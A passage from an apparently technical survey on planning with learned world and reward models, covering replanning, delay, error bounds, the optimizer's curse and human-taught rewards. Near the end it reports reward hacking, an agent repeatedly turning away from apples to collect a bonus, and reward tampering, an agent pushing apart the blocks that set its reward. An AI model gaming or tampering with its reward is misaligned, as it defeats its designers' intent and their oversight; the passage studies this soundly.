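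Shortening the horizon saves time as well as computation, but people may then have to supply intermediate goals. V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one step ahead. To have it move an object, its users supplied one image of the arm holding the object, another of the object near its destination, and a third of the finished task. The controller switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without the first two images, a one-step planner would not favor grasping the object, because grasping alone doesn't make the scene look much more like the final image.

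### Replanning less often

Carrying out $m$ actions from each plan before replanning divides the planning computation by $m$. The apple-arena agent replanned every 50 actions, and its planning took a quarter of an hour. Replanning after every action would have taken about twelve and a half hours. The drawback of replanning less often is that the agent doesn't use new observations until it makes its next plan.

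One compromise is to replan only when the predictions fail. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule for this that works with existing planners and needs no training. The controller stores the predicted states along with the plan. After each action, it compares the observed state with the predicted one and replans if the gap exceeds a tolerance.

The earlier example of the agent on a line shows why the tolerance matters. Under its first plan, the gaps after each action were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent keeps its plan after the first action, makes a new one after the second and stops at its target, 4. With a tolerance of 0.9, it takes the third action too, and the gap exceeds the tolerance only at 5, after the agent has passed the target.

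AdaReP adjusts the tolerance as the agent acts:

$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\epsilon_0\,e^{-\alpha_\delta \bar d_{t+1}}\,e^{-\alpha_L \bar L_t}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the largest tolerance, $\bar d$ is the recent average gap between prediction and observation, and $\bar L$ estimates how far the state moves for each unit of action. The constants $\alpha_\delta$ and $\alpha_L$ set how strongly the tolerance depends on $\bar d$ and $\bar L$, respectively. When a robot opens a door, for example, a small movement of the hand turns the door much further near the hinge than near the handle, so $\bar L$ rises near the hinge and the controller replans sooner.

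Cheng and colleagues support this design with a bound on *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best possible actions under the true dynamics. For a controller that always reuses its plan for $m$ steps, the bound contains the term

$$m\,\bigl(L^{(m)}\bigr)^2E,$$

where $E$ is the total prediction error and $L^{(m)}$ is the largest factor by which the system can magnify a disturbance over $m$ steps. If disturbances can grow by 10% per step, this factor is 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50. The bound describes the worst case under assumptions that include small errors, so it doesn't predict how much a given robot would lose. It does explain why a reuse length that works in one phase of a task can fail in another.

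In experiments, the rule saved a lot of computation with little loss in performance. With TD-MPC2 on 30 simulated control tasks, it cut the number of predictions by 54.5% and the running time by 50.3%, while the average score stayed close to that of replanning at every step. On a simulated desk, Cheng and colleagues tuned the rule to lower the success rate by at most two percentage points, and it cut predictions by 59.2% with one image-predicting model and 34.9% with another. On a real Franka robot arm, it cut predictions by more than 80% and succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts, compared with 34 for planning at every step, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

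The savings shrink when observations are unreliable. Noise or blur in the camera image changes the encoded state even if the robot is exactly where it should be, so the controller replans unnecessarily. This wastes time but is safer than failing to replan when needed.

### Letting a network propose the plans

If a policy network already produces good actions, the search can start close to them. Crosby and colleagues sample plans around the policy's output. In their simulated tasks, a plan consists of 60 numbers (ten actions with six numbers each), but they vary it in only 13 directions, which account for 98% of the variation in recorded actions. This makes the search much smaller, but it rarely includes plans unlike the recorded ones. The planner will probably miss an unusual movement even when a new situation requires one.

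Other designs replace most of the search. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that proposes actions in four stages and evaluates the world model four times, without a population of candidates. It takes about 32 milliseconds per plan and 2% to 6% of the arithmetic that LeWM uses with CEM. Some of that reduction arises because LeWM's original code encodes the same images again in every iteration. The two models also ran at different numerical precisions, which makes their times hard to compare. *LeWAM* (2026) keeps a set of sampled plans and improves them with gradients. On the Puzzle task, it took 16.3 milliseconds per plan, compared with 731 for LeWM with CEM.

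*LeWAM* also did better on Push-T than the slower planner, LeWM with CEM. It reached 94.7% of goals 25 steps away, against 68.7%, and 43.3% of goals 100 steps away, against 2.7%. A planner can search less without producing worse plans if its search method suits the model.

The most drastic way to reduce computation per decision is to train a policy to copy the planner and then drop the search. Each decision then takes one pass through the policy, but generating the training examples takes a lot of computation. In the apple arena, a thousand attempts would have occupied the 50 machines for more than ten days. The result is also a trained policy, with the limits that planning was meant to avoid. Rahtz and colleagues trained each of their dynamics models for about two weeks on eight GPUs, but a reward model for only about an hour on one. A planner would therefore need only that hour of training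 and some new human scores for a new task in the same arena, while a distilled policy would also need new examples and another round of training.

*V-JEPA 2* suggests a milder version, in which a policy trained inside the world model provides the starting point for each search. The planner still chooses the final action, so changing the goal can still affect what the robot does. A poor starting point, however, may make the search slower or its result worse.

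### Delay as a safety problem

In the apple arena, the 50 actions between observations take 0.83 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 83 centimetres in that time, so it would hit an obstacle placed 50 centimetres in front of it just after an observation, even if its models were perfect.

Planning time adds to the delay. Suppose a robot looks, stands still for a time $T$ while it plans, and then carries out $m$ actions that each last $\Delta$. If something happens just after it looks, the robot sees it only after $T+m\Delta$ and then needs another $T$ to plan a response. The longest delay is

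$$2T+m\Delta.$$

For V-JEPA 2-AC, with $T=16$ seconds and $m=1$, this is over half a minute. A robot arm can hold still for that long, and these arms finished each action before starting the next. But holding still is safe only while nothing else moves, and a car in traffic or a drone in the air can't do it.

The apple-arena agent didn't face this problem because its simulator could pause while it planned. A real robot could try to compute the next plan while carrying out the current one, but planning could take no longer than $m\Delta$. Even if the agent used all 100 actions of each plan, it would have 1.7 seconds for a computation that took about 50 seconds. It would also have to plan from a predicted position, since it wouldn't yet have reached the place where the new plan starts.

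Replanning more often isn't always worth the computation. When Crosby and colleagues carried out two actions per plan instead of five, success in four simulated kitchen tasks went from 82.3% to 81.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Little moves in these scenes except the robot and what it touches, so they are a weak test of reaction time. On the real robot, the extra computation meant that 20% fewer control steps fit within the 30-second limit, but the planner's corrections still raised overall success.

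AdaReP reduces the delay by checking the state after every action, even when it keeps the old plan. The agent can then respond to a surprise after one action and one round of planning, if the surprise shows up in the state it monitors. On the Franka arm, Cheng and colleagues used physical state rather than camera images. If that state covers only the robot and the door, the gap would stay small when a person reached into the robot's path, and the robot would keep following its plan until it touched them.

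## What theory says about planning with wrong models

A faster computer shortens the delay between observing and acting, but it doesn't correct the models. Even a planner that instantly finds the plan with the highest predicted total reward can lose reward if its dynamics model or reward model is wrong. Theory gives an upper bound on this loss, but under assumptions that learned models often don't meet.

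### The basic error bound

Suppose a plan has $H$ fixed actions, with true rewards between 0 and 1 and no discount. Suppose also that the reward model is off by at most $d$ in any state, and that the dynamics model's next-state probabilities are off by at most $e$ in *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. If a robot has a 5% chance of slipping and the model predicts 2%, with no other difference, the total variation is 0.03.

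Now imagine running the plan in the real world and in the model side by side, from the same starting state. While both are in the same state, the next step separates them with probability at most $e$. After $t$ steps, the probability that they have separated is therefore at most $te$. Rewards differ by at most 1, so separation changes the expected reward at that point by at most $te$, and the reward model adds an error of at most $d$. Summing over the plan gives

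$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(d+te)\;=\;Hd+\frac{eH(H-1)}{2},$$

where $J$ is the plan's true expected return and $\hat J$ the predicted one. The sum starts at $t=0$ because the first reward depends on the current state, which needs no prediction. If the controller instead scores the state that follows each action, $H(H-1)$ becomes $H(H+1)$.

If this limit is $B$, the chosen plan's true return is at least its predicted return minus $B$. Its predicted return is at least that of the truly best plan, whose return the models underestimate by at most $B$. The chosen plan's true return is therefore at most $2B$ below the best plan's. If the search misses the plan with the highest predicted return, the $2B$ bound grows by the difference in predicted return between that plan and the chosen one.

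For $H=100$, $e=0.001$ and $d=0.01$, the reward error contributes at most 1 and the dynamics error at most 4.95. The models therefore misjudge any plan by at most 5.95, and the chosen plan loses at most 11.9 out of a possible 100. The dynamics error is ten times smaller per step but can contribute almost five times as much, because an early divergence can make every later reward prediction wrong. With $e=0.01$, the limit on the loss is 101, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

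This argument is a form of the *simulation lemma*, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit to Kearns and Singh (2002). Lobel and Parr also tightened it. The term $te$ counts too much, since two runs that have already separated can't separate again. The probability that they are still together after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$, which leads to

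$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\;H-(1-d)\,\frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}.$$

In the example, this lowers $B$ from 5.95 to 5.74, and with $e=0.01$ from 50.5 to 37.2. A simple case reaches the limit exactly. The real agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step, while the model predicts a reward of $1-d$ and a chance $e$ at every step of dropping into a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees have to come from how the model is trained, not from a sharper analysis of the same errors.

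Total variation is a poor measure for robots with continuous positions. When the agent on a line moved to 2 and its model predicted 1.6, the total variation was 1, the worst possible value, although the prediction was close enough to be useful. For such systems it makes more sense to measure distance. If each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the true dynamics multiply any existing gap by at most $L$ per step, the gap after $t$ steps is at most

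$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

With $L=1$, this is $50\varepsilon$ after 50 steps. With $L=1.1$, it is about $1{,}164\varepsilon$. The reward lost to such a gap depends on how sharply the reward changes with position, and the reward changes all at once at the edge of a platform.

### Accurate on average

Both versions of the bound require small errors in every state that any candidate plan might reach, but training gives only a small average error on the recorded data.

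Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect everywhere else. Its average error is 0.001, the same as before. But a plan that enters this state with its first action could be misjudged by 99 points out of 100. If the recordings never include the state, the error there doesn't affect the average.

A model can judge a plan well if it is accurate on the states and actions that the plan visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the states and actions that a policy visits inside the learned model. If a plan visits no state and action more than $C$ times as often as the recordings do, the model's average error on that plan is at most $C$ times its average error on the recordings. A plan that spends nearly all its time in the rare state above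 has a $C$ of about 1,000. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a related bound that measures the error on the training data and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. A planner can keep that term small by imitating the recorded behaviour, but then it can't improve much on that behaviour.

Overrated plans do more damage than underrated ones. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove this for any choice based on an inaccurate score. In the notation used here, with $A^*$ the truly best plan and $\hat A$ the chosen one,

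$$J(A^*)-J(\hat A)\;\le\;\min_A\bigl[J(A^*)-\hat J(A)\bigr]+\max_A\bigl[\hat J(A)-J(A)\bigr].$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good plan that the models don't underrate much. The second is small only if the models don't overrate any plan much, so a single large overestimate can ruin the guarantee. Expert demonstrations help with the first term because they make the models accurate near good behavior, but they do little for the second. Buckman and colleagues describe cases in which an agent performs badly despite having almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy.

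They expect this to be common in practice. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and most of the bad ones are missing from the data, so the models will overrate some of them, and the highest-rated policy will probably be bad. This part of the argument is informal and concerns typical tasks in which an agent chooses a policy from a fixed dataset.

A planner takes the maximum only over the plans its search can propose. Restricting the search to simple shapes, as in the apple arena, therefore also leaves fewer plans whose value the models could overestimate.

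### The optimizer's curse

A planner can overrate its chosen plan even when its model is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that we should expect the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

Suppose $N$ plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted returns are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the largest error, so on average it overrates its choice by $\sigma m_N$, where

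$$m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of a standard normal variable and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that it falls below $z$. The integrand covers the case where one of the $N$ errors equals $z$ and the other $N-1$ are lower. The value of $m_N$ is 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

It grows slowly because extreme Gaussian errors are rare. For any $\lambda>0$,

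$$e^{\lambda m_N}\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda\max_i Z_i}\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda Z_i}\bigr]\;=\;N e^{\lambda^2/2},$$

where the $Z_i$ are the errors divided by $\sigma$. Taking logarithms gives $m_N\le \ln N/\lambda+\lambda/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so $m_N\le\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

If the plans are equally good, choosing the one with the highest predicted value does no harm, although that prediction is too high. The planner can also do fairly well when the plans' true values are far apart. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

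Serious losses occur when the models are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose there is one familiar plan with a true return of 1, which the models predict exactly, and several unfamiliar plans with a true return of 0 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner chooses an unfamiliar plan only if the models overestimate its return by more than two standard deviations. With 10 unfamiliar plans, the planner still picks the good one 79% of the time. With 100, it does so 10% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never, so a more thorough search makes this planner worse.

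In practice, plans' errors aren't independent. Candidate plans start from the same state and often share their first few actions, so they share many errors. An error common to all plans changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. If the errors of any two plans have correlation $\rho$, the expected overestimate falls to $\sigma m_N\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is about $1.25\sigma$ for 100 plans and $\rho=0.75$.

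The search method can instead increase the overestimate. CEM samples each new batch near the highest-scoring plans from the last one, so if those plans scored well because of a model error, the next batch concentrates on plans with the same error. Gradient ascent changes a plan to raise its predicted score, even where the real score wouldn't rise. Neither method amounts to a fixed number of independent draws, and a neural network's errors needn't be Gaussian or average out to zero. The figures of 2.5 and 3.2 standard deviations therefore illustrate the effect, but they can't be used to predict how much a given planner will overrate its plans. That prediction requires measurements of plans that score well in the model and fail when carried out.

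### A shorter horizon for a poorer model

Because errors build up along a plan, a controller may do better by ignoring the distant future. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the controller plans only the first $h$. It loses at most $2B$ on those steps, where $B$ is computed for a plan of length $h$, and at most $100-h$ on the rest. With $e=0.01$, $d=0.01$ and the tighter bound, planning all 100 steps limits the loss to 74.5, while planning 68 limits it to 70.0. With $e=0.001$, planning all 100 steps gives the better guarantee.

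Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, identified overfitting as a second reason to look less far ahead. They set the horizon through the discount factor. The task has a discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent can plan with a lower discount $\gamma$, looking about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead.

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so if there are no ties, just one policy can be optimal, whatever the dynamics. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible dynamics, until nearly all of them are. An agent with a long horizon therefore chooses among more policies from the same data, and is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the estimated model.

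Their bound puts the two effects together. Assume a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, known rewards between 0 and 1, and $n$ recorded transitions for every state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

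where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under discount $\gamma$. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of planning with an estimated model. It rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data.

The bound gives the direction of the effect but is far too loose to set a horizon. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples of each pair, $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, it allows a loss in the thousands, though the maximum possible return is 100. Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random problems of this size with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$, estimating a model of each from limited data. The loss was U-shaped in $\gamma$, and the best $\gamma$ increased with the amount of data.

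This supports TD-MPC's practice of lengthening the horizon as the model improves. The 2022 survey also says that some researchers keep rollouts below about ten steps because the error grows quadratically. The drawback is that a short-horizon planner relies more on its value function for distant rewards.

### More accurate predictions and worse control

If the errors shrink to zero everywhere, the loss does too. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether each improvement in a model's predictions also improves control. They used a CEM planner on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run.

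They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second. For each model, they measured the reward the planner earned and the likelihood, which is high when the model assigns high probability to the next states that occurred. On recordings of expert behaviour, the planner tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood, though there were many exceptions. On data that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear relationship. They call this *objective mismatch*, because training optimises the likelihood rather than the reward the planner earns.

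Lambert and colleagues then searched for changes to one of the pole-balancing models that would lower the planner's reward while keeping the likelihood high. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the result shows only that they exist. But during ordinary training too, the pole-balancing planner earned the most reward at a very different point from the one where the prediction error was lowest.

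A likely cause is that the likelihood weights every recorded transition equally, while the planner's success depends on a few of them. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. The planner then learned the pole-balancing task from less data, though results became more variable with larger datasets. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which may make a planner unnecessary.

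In a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that prediction accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. The problem remains in recent world models. A planner that adapts its model during deployment observes only the results of actions it has taken. It can learn to predict these results well but never try the action that would reach the goal, because its model is wrong about that action.

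*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) addresses this by adapting the model to reduce both the usual prediction error on recent observations and the predicted distance to the goal across the planner's candidate plans. The second objective changes the model, not the plans, which makes the model optimistic about plans that the agent hasn't tried. In tests with altered images, objects or dynamics, adapting the model for accuracy alone raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over a frozen model, and the combined objective raised it by 13.5. In one navigation task with corrupted images, both kinds of adaptation made the planner worse.

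Deliberate optimism makes sense when an agent can learn from a failed plan and try again. Mete and colleagues' agents can replan up to 30 times, so a failed plan wastes a step but produces an observation that corrects the model. Buckman and colleagues instead recommend lowering the scores of uncertain choices, which makes sense when an agent gets no such correction because it learns from a fixed dataset, or can't use one, like a robot that has driven off a platform.

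### Accurate rewards and bad plans

A reward model can also have low error on its training data and still lead the planner to a high-regret plan, one that earns far less reward than the best plan.

Suppose the dynamics model is perfect and the reward model is correct except in one corner of a room, which makes up 0.1% of the labelled examples. The true reward there is 0, but the model predicts 1. Elsewhere the agent can earn at most 0.9 per step. The average error on the labels is 0.001, and a test set collected in the same way would give about the same figure. But the planner sends the agent to the corner and keeps it there, predicting a return of nearly 100. The agent earns almost nothing, when it could have earned about 90.

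A low enough average error would rule this out. If the corner makes up a share $p$ of the examples and the average error is $\bar d$, the error in the corner is at most $\bar d/p$. With $p=0.001$ and $\bar d=0.0001$, the model could predict at most 0.1 there, and the planner would avoid it. This works only if there are enough examples of every place the agent could reach. If people label only clips of competent driving, $p$ is zero for many of the places where the reward matters most. ReQueST addresses part of this problem by having users check imagined behaviour with very high scores, where an overestimate would do the most harm.

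A large reward error can also be harmless. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every reward, all plans of the same length keep their order, so the regret is zero. If plans can end early, the added constant matters because it rewards the agent for prolonging the task. A reward model's error rate is therefore of little use unless we also know where the errors occur and whether they change the ranking of plans.

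The 2022 survey describes reward error as less severe than dynamics error because it grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. This comparison assumes both errors are small everywhere. Labels from people cost more than recordings, so the reward model is often trained on less data, as it was in the apple arena.

### What replanning adds

In general, replanning doesn't lower the worst-case bound. The basic bound applies to a plan that the agent carries out to the end without making new observations, but the simulation lemma also covers controllers that replan, since a controller whose next action depends on what it has observed is a policy in the broad sense. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use their whole history, with errors in both the dynamics and the rewards. Lobel and Parr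 apply the factor of two to a policy that is optimal in the learned model and then runs in the real system.

Model errors accumulate less when the system can recover from mistakes. Suppose that each new plan halves the gap between the robot and its intended path, while model errors add $\varepsilon$ at every step. Then $L=0.5$ in the distance formula above, and the gap never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, however long the task lasts. With no correction and $L=1$, the gap could reach $100\varepsilon$ after 100 steps.

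The analysis by Cheng and colleagues makes this precise for a controller that replans at every step. Its regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{L^2\,C^*E}+L^2E,$$

where $C^*$ is the lowest achievable cost and $E$ the total prediction error. If the lowest cost and the prediction error per step stay constant, both terms grow in proportion to the length of the task, while the bound for a fixed plan grows with its square. The proof needs smooth costs, a long enough horizon, and prediction errors small enough to keep the system close to the ideal path. It also assumes that errors about the distant future have little effect on the current action. Falling off a platform violates these conditions, because no later plan can undo it.

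Other recent guarantees depend on similar assumptions. In *Learning to control switching nonlinear systems with Koopman operator regression* (2026), the controller plans with a learned model and receives feedback from the true system. The bound on the controller's loss holds with high probability if the model's errors don't disrupt the controller's progress too much from one step to the next. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) concerns a robot that follows a target while learning how the target moves. The robot's average regret tends to zero if the learned model can represent the target's motion almost exactly and the motion doesn't switch between patterns. The guarantee weakens gradually when either condition fails.

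*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a formula for a walking robot that updates its model as it moves. Over $T$ steps, the regret is at most of the order of

$$T^{3/4}+\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert e_t\rVert^2},$$

where $e_t$ is the part of the dynamics that the model can't represent. If there is no such part, the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. If $e_t$ keeps a constant size, the second term grows in proportion to $T$, and the average regret may never fall below a fixed level.

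These three controllers learn only the dynamics, so their guarantees don't cover a wrong reward model, and replanning can't correct one. The bounds also limit only a total over the run, so a robot could satisfy them and still hit someone once. Proving that it never breaks a particular limit requires a different kind of guarantee.

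## Experiments in which people taught the reward

How much harm a wrong reward does depends on where its errors are, and when people teach the reward, nobody knows that in advance. Three studies, ReQueST (2019), the apple arena (2022) and DROPJ (2026), trained a reward model on judgements of behaviour, gave it to a planner and counted the accidents. All three used simulations or video games, and in ReQueST the judgements came from programs instead of people.

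### ReQueST's four kinds of query

ReQueST generates short imagined clips, called queries, and the user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. The clips are imagined because a user who labels only an agent's past behavior will rarely see the situations that matter most.

The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks. They train on the same labels but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where labels are plentiful and may differ elsewhere. The reward uses the average of their probabilities.

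To produce a clip $\tau$, a program solves

$$\max_{\tau}\; U(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $U$ measures how useful the labels would be and $p(\tau)$ is the clip's probability under a model of the environment. A large $\lambda$ keeps the clips realistic. With $\lambda=0$, a clip can contain jumps that no real agent could make.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $U$, and each produces a different kind of query:

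- Clips on which the four networks disagree. The measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's probabilities and the ensemble's mean. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and a 10% chance of being neutral, and the other two give the reverse, the disagreement is 0.37. If all four give 50% to each, it is zero, although every network is unsure.
- Clips with the highest predicted reward. If the user labels part of such a clip neutral or unsafe, the label corrects an overestimate that the planner would otherwise have pursued.
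- Clips with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour. Ordinary recordings contain few of these.
- Clips as unlike the labelled ones as possible. They help early on, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide.

After the user has labelled one clip of each kind, the networks retrain and the cycle repeats.

In the navigation task, the test starts next to a trap, far from the training area. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. One baseline acted by planning with its current reward model, and the other acted at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states. Their reward models extrapolated high rewards to positions past the goal, up and to the right, where the trap was. In the test, their agents had a 75% failure rate and never completed the task. ReQueST's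 reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

ReQueST's reward model at first extrapolated wrongly in the same way. In the first clips with the highest predicted reward, the agent was in the far corner. The simulated user labelled those clips neutral, and in later highest-reward clips the agent moved to the goal.

The task was close to ideal for the method, though. Each navigation query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so a program could place the agent inside the trap without finding a route there. The dynamics model was the hand-written movement rule, not a learned one, and the simulated user made no mistakes. Reddy and colleagues call the set-up a sanity check. When they tested the agents in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse, because real behaviour is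 better training data when the test resembles it.

Reddy and colleagues' car-racing game is a harder test, because its dynamics model learned from recordings of a program driving at random. Unrealistic clips were incomprehensible in this game, so the researchers started every clip from a real image and let the dynamics model predict the rest. ReQueST still earned more of the game's true reward than both baselines, which had rarely left the road while collecting labels.

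The queries that helped also differed between the tasks. Removing the lowest-reward clips did the most harm in the racing game, but in navigation only removing the disagreement clips did harm. These results come from three random seeds per method.

### Real people in the apple arena

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated user with contractors, and the random exploration with recordings of people steering. They instructed the contractors to draw a reward curve, or *reward sketch*, that was at zero with no apple in view, at a quarter of its maximum for a distant apple, and near the maximum only for one very close by. The curve was to drop straight to its minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, even if an apple was also near.

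The researchers trained the reward model on 700 sketches of 50-step clips. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the other 200, they used the model trained on the first batch to generate clips with very high or very low predicted reward. A single contractor drew the sketches for each batch.

The arena came in three sizes, but the apples stayed the same distance from the agent's starting point, so a larger arena left more room for error. Training the planner's models involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2, the agent without a dynamics model. All the falls in the planner's training were mistakes contractors made while recording. Once trained, the planner rarely fell, but it ate only two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell off in about half of its attempts.

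The planner was safer than R2D2 but ate a third fewer apples. Part of that gap probably comes from its weaker reward signal rather than from acting safely, because it had only the sketches and the hand-written bonus for eating, while R2D2 learned from the true reward for each apple.

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the agent needed recordings of contractors falling off the edge to learn to avoid it. They removed every recording that contained an accident, retrained the dynamics model and collected a new set of sketches. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. Recordings of contractors coming close to the edge were apparently enough, because the contractors had already marked those moments as bad.

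This wouldn't work for every hazard. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest recording some drops with plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises.

They also tried ReQueST's simpler labels instead of sketches. The agent then barely managed to eat one apple, largely because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, and the "good" label applied only to those moments. A sketch gives information about every step of the approach to an apple. Few sketches were needed, as performance levelled off after about 250.

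### A reward the agent can tamper with

In another version of the arena, the agent can interfere with its own reward. Two red blocks stand on the floor, and the distance between them sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives. When they are about a metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of $r$, the environment moves one block $r$ metres further from the other.

If the agent bumps into the block that the environment moves, the error lasts only until the next step, when the environment puts the block back. If the agent pushes the other block, every reward is wrong until the end of the attempt.

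R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward permanently high. Eating an apple then no longer changed the reward, so R2D2 barely learned the task. The planner was the only agent that could collect apples in this arena. It touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge in the other version, mainly in the small arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid on the way to the apples.

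This experiment shows clearly why the source of a reward matters, but it doesn't show that planning prevents tampering. The planner's reward came from contractors' sketches, not through the blocks. The contractors watched clips away from the arena and were told to mark contact with a block as bad. A policy trained on the same sketches would have had the same protection.

Rahtz and colleagues also could start the agent only where it would see the blocks, because the dynamics model predicted blocks in arbitrary places if they weren't visible in the first image.

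### How the apple-arena agent failed

Some failures began in the dynamics model. In its predictions, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractor saw the same images and had to judge the distance to an apple that was only partly visible.

The reward model also had errors. It occasionally gave no reward for an apple in plain view. More often, its output fluctuated with the shimmering or failed to rise steadily on the way to an apple. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the poor images caused most of these errors, but they couldn't rule out inconsistent sketches as a cause.

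The hand-written bonus led to *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The agent gets the 100 points when a high predicted reward suddenly drops, which happens when it eats an apple but also when the apple leaves its view. The agent would walk up to an apple, then repeatedly turn sharply away and look back, collecting the bonus each time it turned away.

The size of the bonus could also reverse the contractors' priorities, which put avoiding the edge ahead of eating apples. The lowest score a sketch can teach is −1 per step, which adds up to about −63 over a 100-step plan with the discount of 0.99. If the discount also applies to the bonus, a predicted apple within the first 45 steps is worth more than 64 points. A plan in which the agent eats an apple early and spends every step at the edge would therefore score higher than one in which it stays safe and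 eats nothing.

A planner explicitly scores alternative plans, so when the agent does something odd, researchers can replay the plans it rejected. A policy network doesn't offer this. Rahtz and colleagues replayed the rejected plans from an attempt in which the agent saw an apple but walked in the opposite direction. Some of those plans went to the apple, but the reward model had assigned no reward for doing so, so the fault was in the reward model and not in the search.

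They also loaded the state in which the agent had failed into the dynamics model and steered from there by keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. If the agent had stopped just short of an apple, they could move closer and see whether the predicted reward stopped rising or the predicted image became incoherent. Both techniques explain a failure after it happens, but they don't show whether inspecting plans beforehand makes an agent safer.

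The researchers could in principle have tested the whole agent inside the dynamics model before deploying it, but they say the model wasn't good enough. It didn't stay coherent for a full 900-step attempt or match the arena closely, and the test would have required both.

The reward model's error on sketches held back from training also correlated poorly with how well the agent did. One reason is that the sketched clips didn't cover the states the agent later visited. Another is that the bonus depended on exact thresholds, so a small error in the predicted reward could decide whether an apple counted. Rahtz and colleagues instead ran the agent in the arena with different settings for the reward model and kept those that did best. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in the real world, where each bad setting might cause an accident.

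In the safety figures, the planner's training total counts only the contractors' falls, so it excludes any falls during this tuning. R2D2's total probably excludes any falls during its tuning runs too.

### From scores to comparisons

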